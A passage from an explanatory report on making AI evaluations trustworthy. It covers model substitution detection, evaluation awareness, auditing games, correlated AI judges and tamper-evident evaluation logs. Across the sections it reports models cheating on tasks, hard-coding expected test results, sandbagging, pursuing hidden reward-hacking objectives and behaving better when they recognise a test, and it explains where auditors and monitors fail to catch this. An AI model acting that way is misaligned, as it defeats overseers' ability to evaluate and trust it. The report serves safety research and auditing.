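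Meta had labelled the entry experimental, but many people assumed it was the model Meta had released. Once they could use the released version, they noticed it lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled style. In a statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules and added the public version to the leaderboard. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the public version ranked 32nd.

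Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have known the details first-hand.

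A developer can also serve more than one model under a single name without hiding it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a filter checked each prompt for risky subjects before it reached the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. Software developers who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal unless they turned on the same fallback. In one of the apps, the change of model appeared only in a separate log, so evaluators had to search for it.

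Evaluators had to decide what they were measuring. Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 at 93% on graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged ones, and at 56% when refusals counted as failures. Both scores are accurate, but neither measures what Fable 5 alone could do on all the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an abstract reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the secret test questions for 30 days.

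### Detecting a substituted model

Researchers have developed several ways to check from the outside which model is answering. Much of this work concerns resellers, who can save money by charging for an expensive model and using a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. The researchers compared 24 of the models offered by three of these services with the official versions, and 11 failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen prompts. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the unofficial ones.

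Such a fingerprint is probabilistic, and the three services may not be typical of the other 14. Zhang and colleagues caution that passing the test once does not show a service will use the same model later. Their results are still a warning for AI evaluation, because some of the papers may contain safety findings about models their authors never tested.

A service that substitutes another model for only some requests is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, offers a test for models with public weights.

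1. The auditor sends a batch of prompts to the service and runs each answer through its own copy of the model. For every word or part of a word, the copy gives the probability it would have assigned to it. The auditor adds up how much more surprising the whole answer is than the model's own answers usually are, and divides by the standard deviation to get a score, *z*.
2. Honest services use different settings for randomness, and these shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore finds the setting at which the scores for the whole batch balance out to about zero.
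3. It counts the answers that still have a *z* above 3. If there are more than honest settings would normally produce, it flags the service.

With 200 prompts, the test costs less than 16 US cents in service fees. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. It wrongly flagged each honest service at most 6.9% of the time. In one experiment, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, as served by its developer. The test never detected it when it supplied a tenth of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when it supplied a quarter. This is a serious gap for safety work, since a developer that swapped models would probably use a closely related one.

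Other methods do not need the weights. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, 2026) ask a service for random numbers or strings, which different models produce in recognisably different ways, and estimate what fraction of requests go to a different model. *KBF* (2026) compares the limits of what two services' models know. It detected all 155 substitutions its authors tried and raised no false alarms in 16 control tests.

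KBF assumes that the developer's official service is genuine. That makes sense for catching a reseller, but it can't show that the developer is selling the model that evaluators tested. An evaluator could record one fingerprint before release and another afterwards. If they differed, the developer might have swapped the model or only added a safeguard. A dishonest service could also recognise an audit and send the audit's prompts to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes earlier work in which services escaped detection by substituting at random or by evading benchmarks. Attested runs, which a later section describes, approach the problem from the developer's side by having hardware sign a statement of what it executed.

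### When a model recognises a test

Evaluators and users may see different behaviour even if they all use exactly the same system, because the model may respond to signs that somebody is testing it. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". The resulting difference in behaviour is like a split view, except that no operator has to maintain it and the developer may not know about it.

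Models can tell many tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open models. For every model, the best classifier, given a random test prompt and a random ordinary prompt, picked out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some models also write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often done so. Anthropic said it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

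Measurements disagree on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activity to make recognition weaker or stronger. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic weakened recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about the same experiment, points out that this would be expected if recognising a test had been holding back the misbehaviour.

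A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models which detect a test may try harder to pass it, or may comply more readily with harmful requests because no real harm seems possible. The effect also depends on what the model thinks is being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, one open model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities than when it wrote that the user was testing its limits.

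Other studies found little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap (a difference in how readily they complied depending on the context) above 1%. That paper and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) both cite a 2026 experiment on open models in which written statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers. However, the second paper also cites a 2025 experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested did change how often models acted covertly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported a significant rise in stated awareness but "only modest behavioral effects".

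The newest models may be more sensitive to being told that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an experiment in which two Claude models could complete a task by cheating. Adding a line at the start of the prompt that said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and this comparison relied on one task. Fable 5.2 also cheated on another task, an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws.

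Anthropic's own figures support this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that automated reviewers with access to Mythos 5.2's internal activity found that it had treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of behavioural audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly says what the effect was. If recognising the test made the model slightly more polite, the audit's conclusions would hold, but if it stopped the model from deceiving a user, they might not.

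Together, the studies suggest that recognition has little effect in many models and a large effect in some, and that the direction varies. An evaluator therefore has to measure the effect for the model and kind of task it is testing, because adding a fixed amount to every failure rate would not correct for it.

Telling whether a model has recognised a test is difficult because the model need not mention it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, worked with models that had learned to write code in a particular style more often in tests than in ordinary use. They changed one model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test in it. The model still used the style 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model used it 65 points more often. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore show that it recognised a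 test, but finding no mention of one doesn't rule this out.

Evaluators also can't rely on a single measurement of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring it in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. It recommends that evaluators rewrite test prompts to look like real use, vary their templates, and include control prompts to check that the rewriting itself has not changed the answers.

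### Why comparing notes may not help

Monitors can expose a log's split view by comparing signed tree heads. Comparison also exposed the mismatch between Llama 4's leaderboard entry and the released model. The experimental version on the leaderboard had a different style in almost every conversation, so ordinary users quickly saw that theirs was another model.

If a model recognises the tests of five evaluators, all five will probably see careful behaviour and agree with one another, as they would if the model really were careful. In the earlier calculation of redundancy, recognition is a cause that all five share, so a sixth evaluator with similar tests hardly helps. The conflicting evidence is in real use, mostly in private conversations that evaluators cannot read.

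A user who sees the model misbehave has only one run to report. That run doesn't contradict 1,000 clean tests, since the prompt, tools or safeguards may have been different, and even the same setup can give different results by chance. To show that the model behaves worse outside tests, someone would have to collect many real cases and compare their failure rate with that of similar tests. The developer may have the records to do this, but outsiders usually don't and would have to trust the developer's account of the comparison.

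An evaluator can run the same task with and without a clear sign that it is a test, as peralice did. If the results differ, the model responds to that sign. If they don't, the model may be consistent, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. AISI faced the same problem when newer models behaved better in its replay of the July 2026 incident.

### How long a finding lasts

A certificate states when it becomes valid and when it expires. Its log entry remains accurate after the certificate expires, because the CA did sign it. An evaluator's finding also remains an accurate description of some runs on a certain date, but most readers want to know about the product they are using now.

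*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Fable 5's system card, for instance, first appeared on 9 June 2026. By 11 June, Anthropic had changed how one group of the model's safeguards behaved and rewritten the parts of the card that described them. Any outside test of those safeguards done on launch day was out of date by then.

A model's name may also come to refer to a different model. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash when they developed their questions, but before the final evaluation its provider withdrew it and redirected requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. They left the older model out. An evaluator who missed the change would have published the newer model's score under the older model's name. New versions can differ a lot even when their names are similar. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 tries right for 49.7% of the question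 families, compared with 73.7% for Fable 5.2. General claims about models also go out of date quickly. Four days before testing Fable 5.2, peralice had published a post arguing that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. For example, a finding might apply only to one set of weights with a particular version of the safeguards. The paper proposes thorough periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, new reviews after major releases or incidents, and continuous automated checks of the model's behaviour. These checks matter because a finding can lapse on time only if somebody notices the change, but weights on a developer's own computers can change without any outsider seeing a new hash,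 and a fingerprint test may miss a small update.

### Revoking, withdrawing and recalling

When a monitor finds a false certificate, the CA can revoke it or a browser maker can block it without affecting other sites. If the CA revokes a genuine certificate by mistake, the site's owner can order another.

Withdrawing a hosted model can be just as quick, but it affects far more people. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5.21 p.m. and that, to comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer. The statement describes the models as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day,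 according to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced.

The remedy stopped the models from running, but it is harder to say whether it was justified. By Anthropic's account, the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the technique was narrow and that other public models could do the same things without it. Before launch, government testers, AISI and several private organisations had taken part in thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards without finding a general way around them. Outsiders could not compare the two sides' evidence as they could with a disputed certificate. Because a withdrawal cuts off so many people, officials or developers may also wait for stronger evidence before they act.

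Developers have milder remedies, such as tightening a filter or sending risky prompts to an older model. These disrupt fewer users, but they change the system that evaluators tested, so somebody has to check it again.

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can take down its own copy and stop offering the model, but it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded. When TokenRhythm tested its detection method, it found 17 ordinary endpoints, plus others with unusual settings, offering one such model, Qwen3.8-27B. Willison runs the same model on a laptop. A warning about the model might persuade some providers to stop offering it, but someone who wanted to misuse it could keep using a private copy.

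Released weights make tests easier to repeat. Anyone can hash the file to confirm that they have the same model as another evaluator, then rerun a test under the same settings without asking the developer. Many people can therefore check a finding of serious danger, although by then nobody can recall the model.

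## Measuring how good evaluators are

An outside checker can score a certificate monitor against the combined results of several monitors, which approximate the actual list of certificates. Findings about an AI model are harder to combine. Suppose one evaluator out of five reports that a model flatters users into bad decisions. The other four may have missed the flaw or never looked for it, or the first may have misread a few odd transcripts. If another evaluator reports that the model agrees with false statements, that could be the same flaw or a second one.

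The method ecologists use to count fish in a lake can also estimate how many flaws evaluators have missed. If one evaluator finds ten flaws and another finds eight, including four of the same ones, then the second found 40% of the first one's flaws. If it also found 40% of all flaws, there are 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total. Together they have found 14, so about six remain.

The estimate is right only if the two searches are independent. If all eight flaws the second evaluator found were among the first one's ten, the same arithmetic would give a total of ten, suggesting that none were left to find. Two evaluators who share a blind spot would produce this result. Researchers have therefore also planted known flaws in models to see who finds them, had several institutes test the same model, and measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes.

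### Planted flaws

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment of this kind from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores from whatever grades the model instead of doing what people want. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

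Three of the four teams succeeded, a rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 99%. If 30 out of 40 teams had succeeded, the interval would run from 59% to 87%, and with 75 out of 100 it would still run from 65% to 83%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result is only weak evidence of how they would do with a different flaw. The experiment is hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer cannot take part again.

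A test that contains only flawed models also can't show how often evaluators raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by including innocent models. Sandbagging is when a model hides how capable it is. The game involved researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests and three of which had harmless oddities that might look suspicious. A second team had to say which models were sandbagging.

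To win, the second team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and at most 50% confident that any other model was. A referee also had to find the team's evidence reasonably easy to follow. This is a good way to mark an evaluator because it penalises both false alarms and evidence that others can't understand.

The team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three innocent models. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. It identified the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. It could have matched that score by calling all five models sandbaggers, or got three right by calling them all innocent.

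Results depended on the type of access. Transcripts and prompting led to many of the false alarms. Readings of internal activity pointed to one of the sandbaggers, but they also gave false alarms, and the team could not tell when to trust them. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagger's full performance. It also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. This matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, because the training reveals that either way.

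Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models, including five from an easier practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

### Detection rates on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues got a larger sample by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained each of 14 behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations, into a model in four ways, which made 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any was right.

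| What the agent could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated auditing tool called Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus control over the raw text that the model continues | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same control, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

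Across all 56 models, the five tools that gave access to a model's internals made little overall difference to the average success rate. They raised it from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the half of the models with the more effective training against confessing.

The internals did contain some useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool that reads internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Agents often failed to use simpler tools too, and never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The AI Assurance Levels described earlier grade an audit largely by what the evaluator can see, but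 these results suggest that how the evaluator uses its access can matter just as much. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, and a stronger agent or a person might well have used the same tools better.

The results also show why different methods are worth more than repetition. One of the 14 behaviours was a bias against AI regulation. On one model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in only one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, but in 15 of 16 when it could choose how the model's answers began and a second model wrote the prompts. If those rates are right, five evaluators who all rely on chat would together find the bias with a probability of

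1 − (15/16)⁵ ≈ 0.28.

If one evaluator uses chat and another uses the better tool, the probability that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (15/16 × 1/16), or about 0.94.

The test probably overstates the agent's ability for two reasons. A run counted as a success even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong, and every model had something to find, so false alarms did not lower the agent's score. The agent made 896 runs with each set of tools, but these covered only 14 behaviours, so the results may be a poor guide to how it would do on others.

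### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

When Google submits its own certificates to a log to test it, the log has to treat them like any others. A flaw planted in an AI model is a less faithful imitation of a natural one, and researchers disagree about whether it makes evaluators look better or worse than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted flaws may be easier to find, because training a model to do one specific thing changes a small, readable part of it, while a flaw that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues say their sandbaggers may have been harder to detect than accidental ones, because a team had deliberately trained them to fool evaluators. On the other hand, further training may restore a planted sandbagger's performance more easily than that of a model that had begun to sandbag for its own reasons.

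Both could be right, because results depend heavily on how a flaw is planted. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% with the training method that made flaws easiest to find and 22.2% with the one that made them hardest to find, although the 14 behaviours were the same. Nobody knows which method produces flaws more like the natural ones in a new commercial model. A score on planted flaws is therefore more useful for comparing two evaluators than for estimating how many real flaws either misses. Even the comparison may not hold for real flaws, since tools that improved results on the easy models often worsened them on the hard ones.

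An examiner who plants a flaw also knows only one thing that the evaluator should find, so they can't tell whether its other findings are mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that their base model already had, so an agent could report a real problem and get no credit for it.

Evaluators may also behave differently in such a test than they normally do. In the games, the investigators knew that somebody had probably tampered with the models. An evaluator on an ordinary assignment might search less thoroughly or stop sooner. To test that, a developer would have to give the evaluator a doctored model as if it were the real one, which could damage trust if the evaluator found out later.

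### Several institutes test one model

Parallel evaluations use real models, and government institutes have been running them since 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a first exercise, in which institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November that year. They used nearly saturated public benchmarks because they wanted to compare their methods rather than learn about the model.

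Teams from the US, the UK and Singapore tested the same model on school mathematics problems and measured scores of 96.4%, 94.8% and 89.9%, respectively. They shared their code and logs and found that they had been extracting the model's answers differently and allowing it different lengths of reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Comparing results served much the same purpose as a watcher, because the Singapore team would have had no particular reason to doubt its figure on its own.

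The second disagreement had no such solution. On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 in the US team's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. The US team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining the prompt. None of the scores is wrong, because each measures the model as that team prompted it. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, the highest score would arguably have mattered most, since an attacker can refine prompts too. Averaging the three scores or discarding the outlier would have hidden that highest score.

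Not every joint test allows such comparisons. In November 2024, the US and UK institutes shared results from testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in parallel, but they had run "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Running different tests lets two evaluators cover more, but one evaluator's results may not reveal the other's mistakes.

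A second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, covered testing in different languages. One of its aims was to compare AI evaluators with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which had participants from eight countries and the European Commission. It moved on to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks.

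In one part, Singapore ran two agents on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. The participants and two AI models then judged the transcripts. Depending on the language, the better AI judge disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases about whether an agent had behaved safely, and the other disagreed in 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the people. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI judges classified the request as harmless.

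The people also sometimes disagreed, for example on whether an agent could send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. When experts disagree about what counts as a failure, two evaluators' scores can differ even if neither has overlooked anything.

The other part concerned hacking, and it shows how much results can vary by chance. Two models each attempted 79 exercises ten times. One model solved 45 of the exercises on some attempts but not others, and the other had mixed results on 39. Two evaluators who ran each exercise only once could therefore easily disagree about which ones a model can solve. Most of the settings the institutes changed had no clear effect on the overall success rate. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect.

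### Singapore and South Korea rank the models differently

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison so far, and also the clearest case of two evaluators reaching different conclusions. It covers 12 office and customer service tasks, half designed by Singapore's institute and half by South Korea's. In one, an agent had to send outside guests a meeting summary without revealing that its company was thinking of suing theirs. Both institutes ran all the tasks ten times on the same three models, with the same marking criteria and AI judge, but each built its own software for running the tests. The table shows how often an agent did everything correctly and safely.

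| Tasks | Model | Singapore's result | South Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Designed by South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within five percentage points of each other, which is impressive for separately built systems. In the sixth, they differ by 23 points. With 60 runs on each side, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred comparisons. Making six comparisons raises the odds of seeing one such gap by luck, but luck is still not a very likely explanation.

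The gap comes almost entirely from how well model B did the work, since both institutes found that it handled data safely in at least 98% of runs on these tasks. In Singapore's tests, B completed the whole task correctly most often (58.3%, against 50.0% for C and 38.3% for A). In South Korea's, it did so least often (35.0%, against 43.3% and 41.7% for the other two). A company that wanted the safest of the three models for these tasks would have chosen B on either institute's results, but one that wanted the model most likely to complete them correctly would have chosen B only on Singapore's.

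Baek and colleagues do not trace the gap to a single cause. The institutes set different limits on how long an agent could work and connected it differently to the AI model that played the user. They kept such differences on purpose, to test whether their findings would hold despite them. An outsider with only one of the two reports may therefore be relying on a ranking that depends on software the report barely mentions.

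The institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has since tried to make evaluations easier to compare. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced its first guidance for third-party evaluators, which covers how to choose benchmarks, report settings and keep logs. Such guidance should prevent accidents like the one with Singapore's mathematics score, but if every evaluator follows the same recommendations, they may also overlook the same things.

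### AI judges make the same mistakes

Singapore and South Korea used the same AI judge, so if it misread a criterion, both institutes' scores would be wrong in the same direction and still agree. People checked a tenth of the transcripts and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in South Korea's. Agreement was far higher than in the earlier exercise, probably in part because the criteria were narrow factual questions, such as whether an email contained a certain password. Still, the judge once praised an agent for protecting sensitive data that the agent had never opened. A person thought the case should not count as a test of safety.

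Evaluators increasingly depend on AI models to conduct tests and read transcripts, because there is too much material for people. One precaution is to use judges from several companies, in case models from the same company make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes. On a multiple-choice leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

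Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs. An AI judge that relies on its own knowledge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, so these shared errors tend to make it overrate models weaker than itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges also favour models that resemble them. A large Qwen model acting as judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The preference remained after they allowed for the models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved, so better judges may not solve the problem.

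Newer studies express this as a number of independent judges. They use the same survey correction that applied earlier to repeated prompts. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. However large the panel, this never exceeds 1/*ρ*. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases.

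Kohli's equivalent figure for human annotators on the same questions was 5.8. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a majority of people defined the right answers, so mistakes that most people share aren't counted.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied more recent models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. For ten judges built from smaller open models, the correlation between errors was 0.21. The table applies the formula to these correlations.

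| Number of judges | Correlation 0.21 (small open models) | Correlation 0.39 (Kohli's panel) | Correlation 0.56 (three leading models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 4.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Other studies found similar results. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges. At those levels, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1.4 to 2 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a different type of commercial system.

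These figures measure how much independent information a panel contains, not how accurate it is. But they are a reason not to treat agreement as proof. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that counted every vote as independent found one system significantly better than another, but a test that allowed for shared errors found no significant difference.

### What a second judge adds

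The earlier calculation for monitors supposed that a tenth of each one's misses had a common cause. For AI judges, the measured correlation can take the place of that guess. If two judges each err on a fraction *q* of the cases, the probability that both err is

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

If each judge is wrong in 8% of cases (*q* = 0.08), as for the three leading models, two independent judges would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 4.8%, roughly seven times as many, which is close to the factor of 7.7 that Hossain and colleagues observed. The second judge then catches only about two fifths of the first one's errors, instead of the 92% it would catch if the two were independent.

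A much less accurate model can be a better second judge if its errors are less correlated with the first judge's. The small open models were wrong about a third of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. If one of them is paired with a leading model, both are wrong in about 3.6% of cases, fewer than with two leading models. But a person would have to settle each disagreement, and the mixed pair would disagree in about 35% of cases, compared with about 6% for the two leading models. An evaluator with few staff might reasonably prefer two leading models, even though they would be wrong together slightly more often.

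A simple majority vote makes poor use of the weaker models. Adding five of them to six leading models doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority of the eleven was right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading models were far less accurate and the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0%. More sophisticated ways of counting votes don't help much either. In Kohli's tests, established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the right answers.

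Hossain and colleagues recommend that people first label a small set of examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. Two judges like the leading models would both be wrong on only about five examples out of 100, so estimating the correlation between their errors with any precision would take several hundred examples. The most worrying behaviours are rare in ordinary transcripts, so somebody may have to produce examples of them on purpose, which again raises the question of how closely planted flaws resemble natural ones.

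## Making an evaluation report checkable by outsiders

Anyone can use two conflicting tree heads to prove that a log operator is at fault, but readers of an evaluator's report have to trust the evaluator. CT's methods could supply some of the missing evidence, and researchers have begun testing parts of the necessary technology on commercial models.

### One test and its log entries

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model will help people break into computers. It writes 500 secret requests, plans to put each to the model four times, and decides that the model passes if at most 20 of the 2,000 answers (1%) give real help. In the test, 31 answers do, so the model fails. An evaluator that hoped for more work from the developer could then raise the limit to 2%, which would let the model pass. The developer could have supplied a more cautious model than the one it sells. Somebody could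 change 31 to 13 in the report, or the report might never appear.

An append-only log like CT's, with witnesses to guard against split views, could expose all four abuses.

1. Before testing, the evaluator writes down its requests, scoring program, number of runs, pass mark and publication date. It hashes each part separately, adding a random number so that nobody can confirm a guess at the contents. It signs the hashes and logs them under its own name, with the publication date in plain text.
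2. The developer logs a signed hash of the model's weights and another of the serving configuration, which includes hidden instructions, filters and settings for randomness.
3. The test takes place as an attested run. The hardware signs a statement of which test, model and configuration it used and what the result was.
4. The signed result enters the log, and the evaluator reveals the pass mark and whatever else it safely can.

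| Abuse | What exposes it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the pass mark | The new pass mark doesn't match the logged hash | A pass mark that was too lenient from the start |
| Swapping the model | The hardware's statement and the developer's entry contain different hashes | A different model in the service sold later, unless that is attested too |
| Altering the result | The hardware's signature doesn't fit the altered figure | A mistake in the scoring program |
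| Dropping a bad report | The publication date passes and the log has no result | Tests that nobody logged |

Anyone can check the evidence of the first three abuses, just as they can check conflicting tree heads. An overdue report is weaker evidence of abuse, because the evaluator may have lost access or run out of money.

Logging plans in advance would also help reveal when a developer privately commissions five evaluators and publishes only one favourable report. If all five had logged their plans, readers would see five plans and one result. But the developer could forbid logging in its contracts, or rehearse in private until the model passed and only then commission a logged test. CT partly prevents this kind of evasion because the main browsers reject certificates without SCTs. For an evaluation log to have a similar effect, regulators or large customers would have to ignore any report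 whose plan was not logged beforehand, and they still could not see private rehearsals.

Confidentiality is another difficulty, because a log entry that names an unreleased model reveals the developer's plans. The evaluator could leave out the developer's name until publication, but readers who saw an overdue entry could then tell only that the evaluator was late with a report, not which developer it was about.

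### Attested runs

An attested run takes place in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains where the signature comes from. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, much as a CA does for websites. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it and signs the hashes. The evaluator and the developer each check the signature and compare the hashes with the ones they expect before the evaluator sends in the questions and the developer sends in the model.

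A hash is useful here only if people know which software it identifies. Trask and colleagues therefore want anyone to be able to compile the public source code and get exactly the same file, at least for everything above the chip's own firmware. One honest person can then expose a substituted program by compiling the code and publishing the mismatched hash, but as with CT's monitors, this works only if someone does the check.

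*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system close to the design above. An enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links hashes of the model, test program and questions to one overall score. The statement then goes into a public log. Customers can later use the model in another enclave, which stops if the model's hash differs from the one in the log, so they have evidence that the model they are served is the one that was tested.

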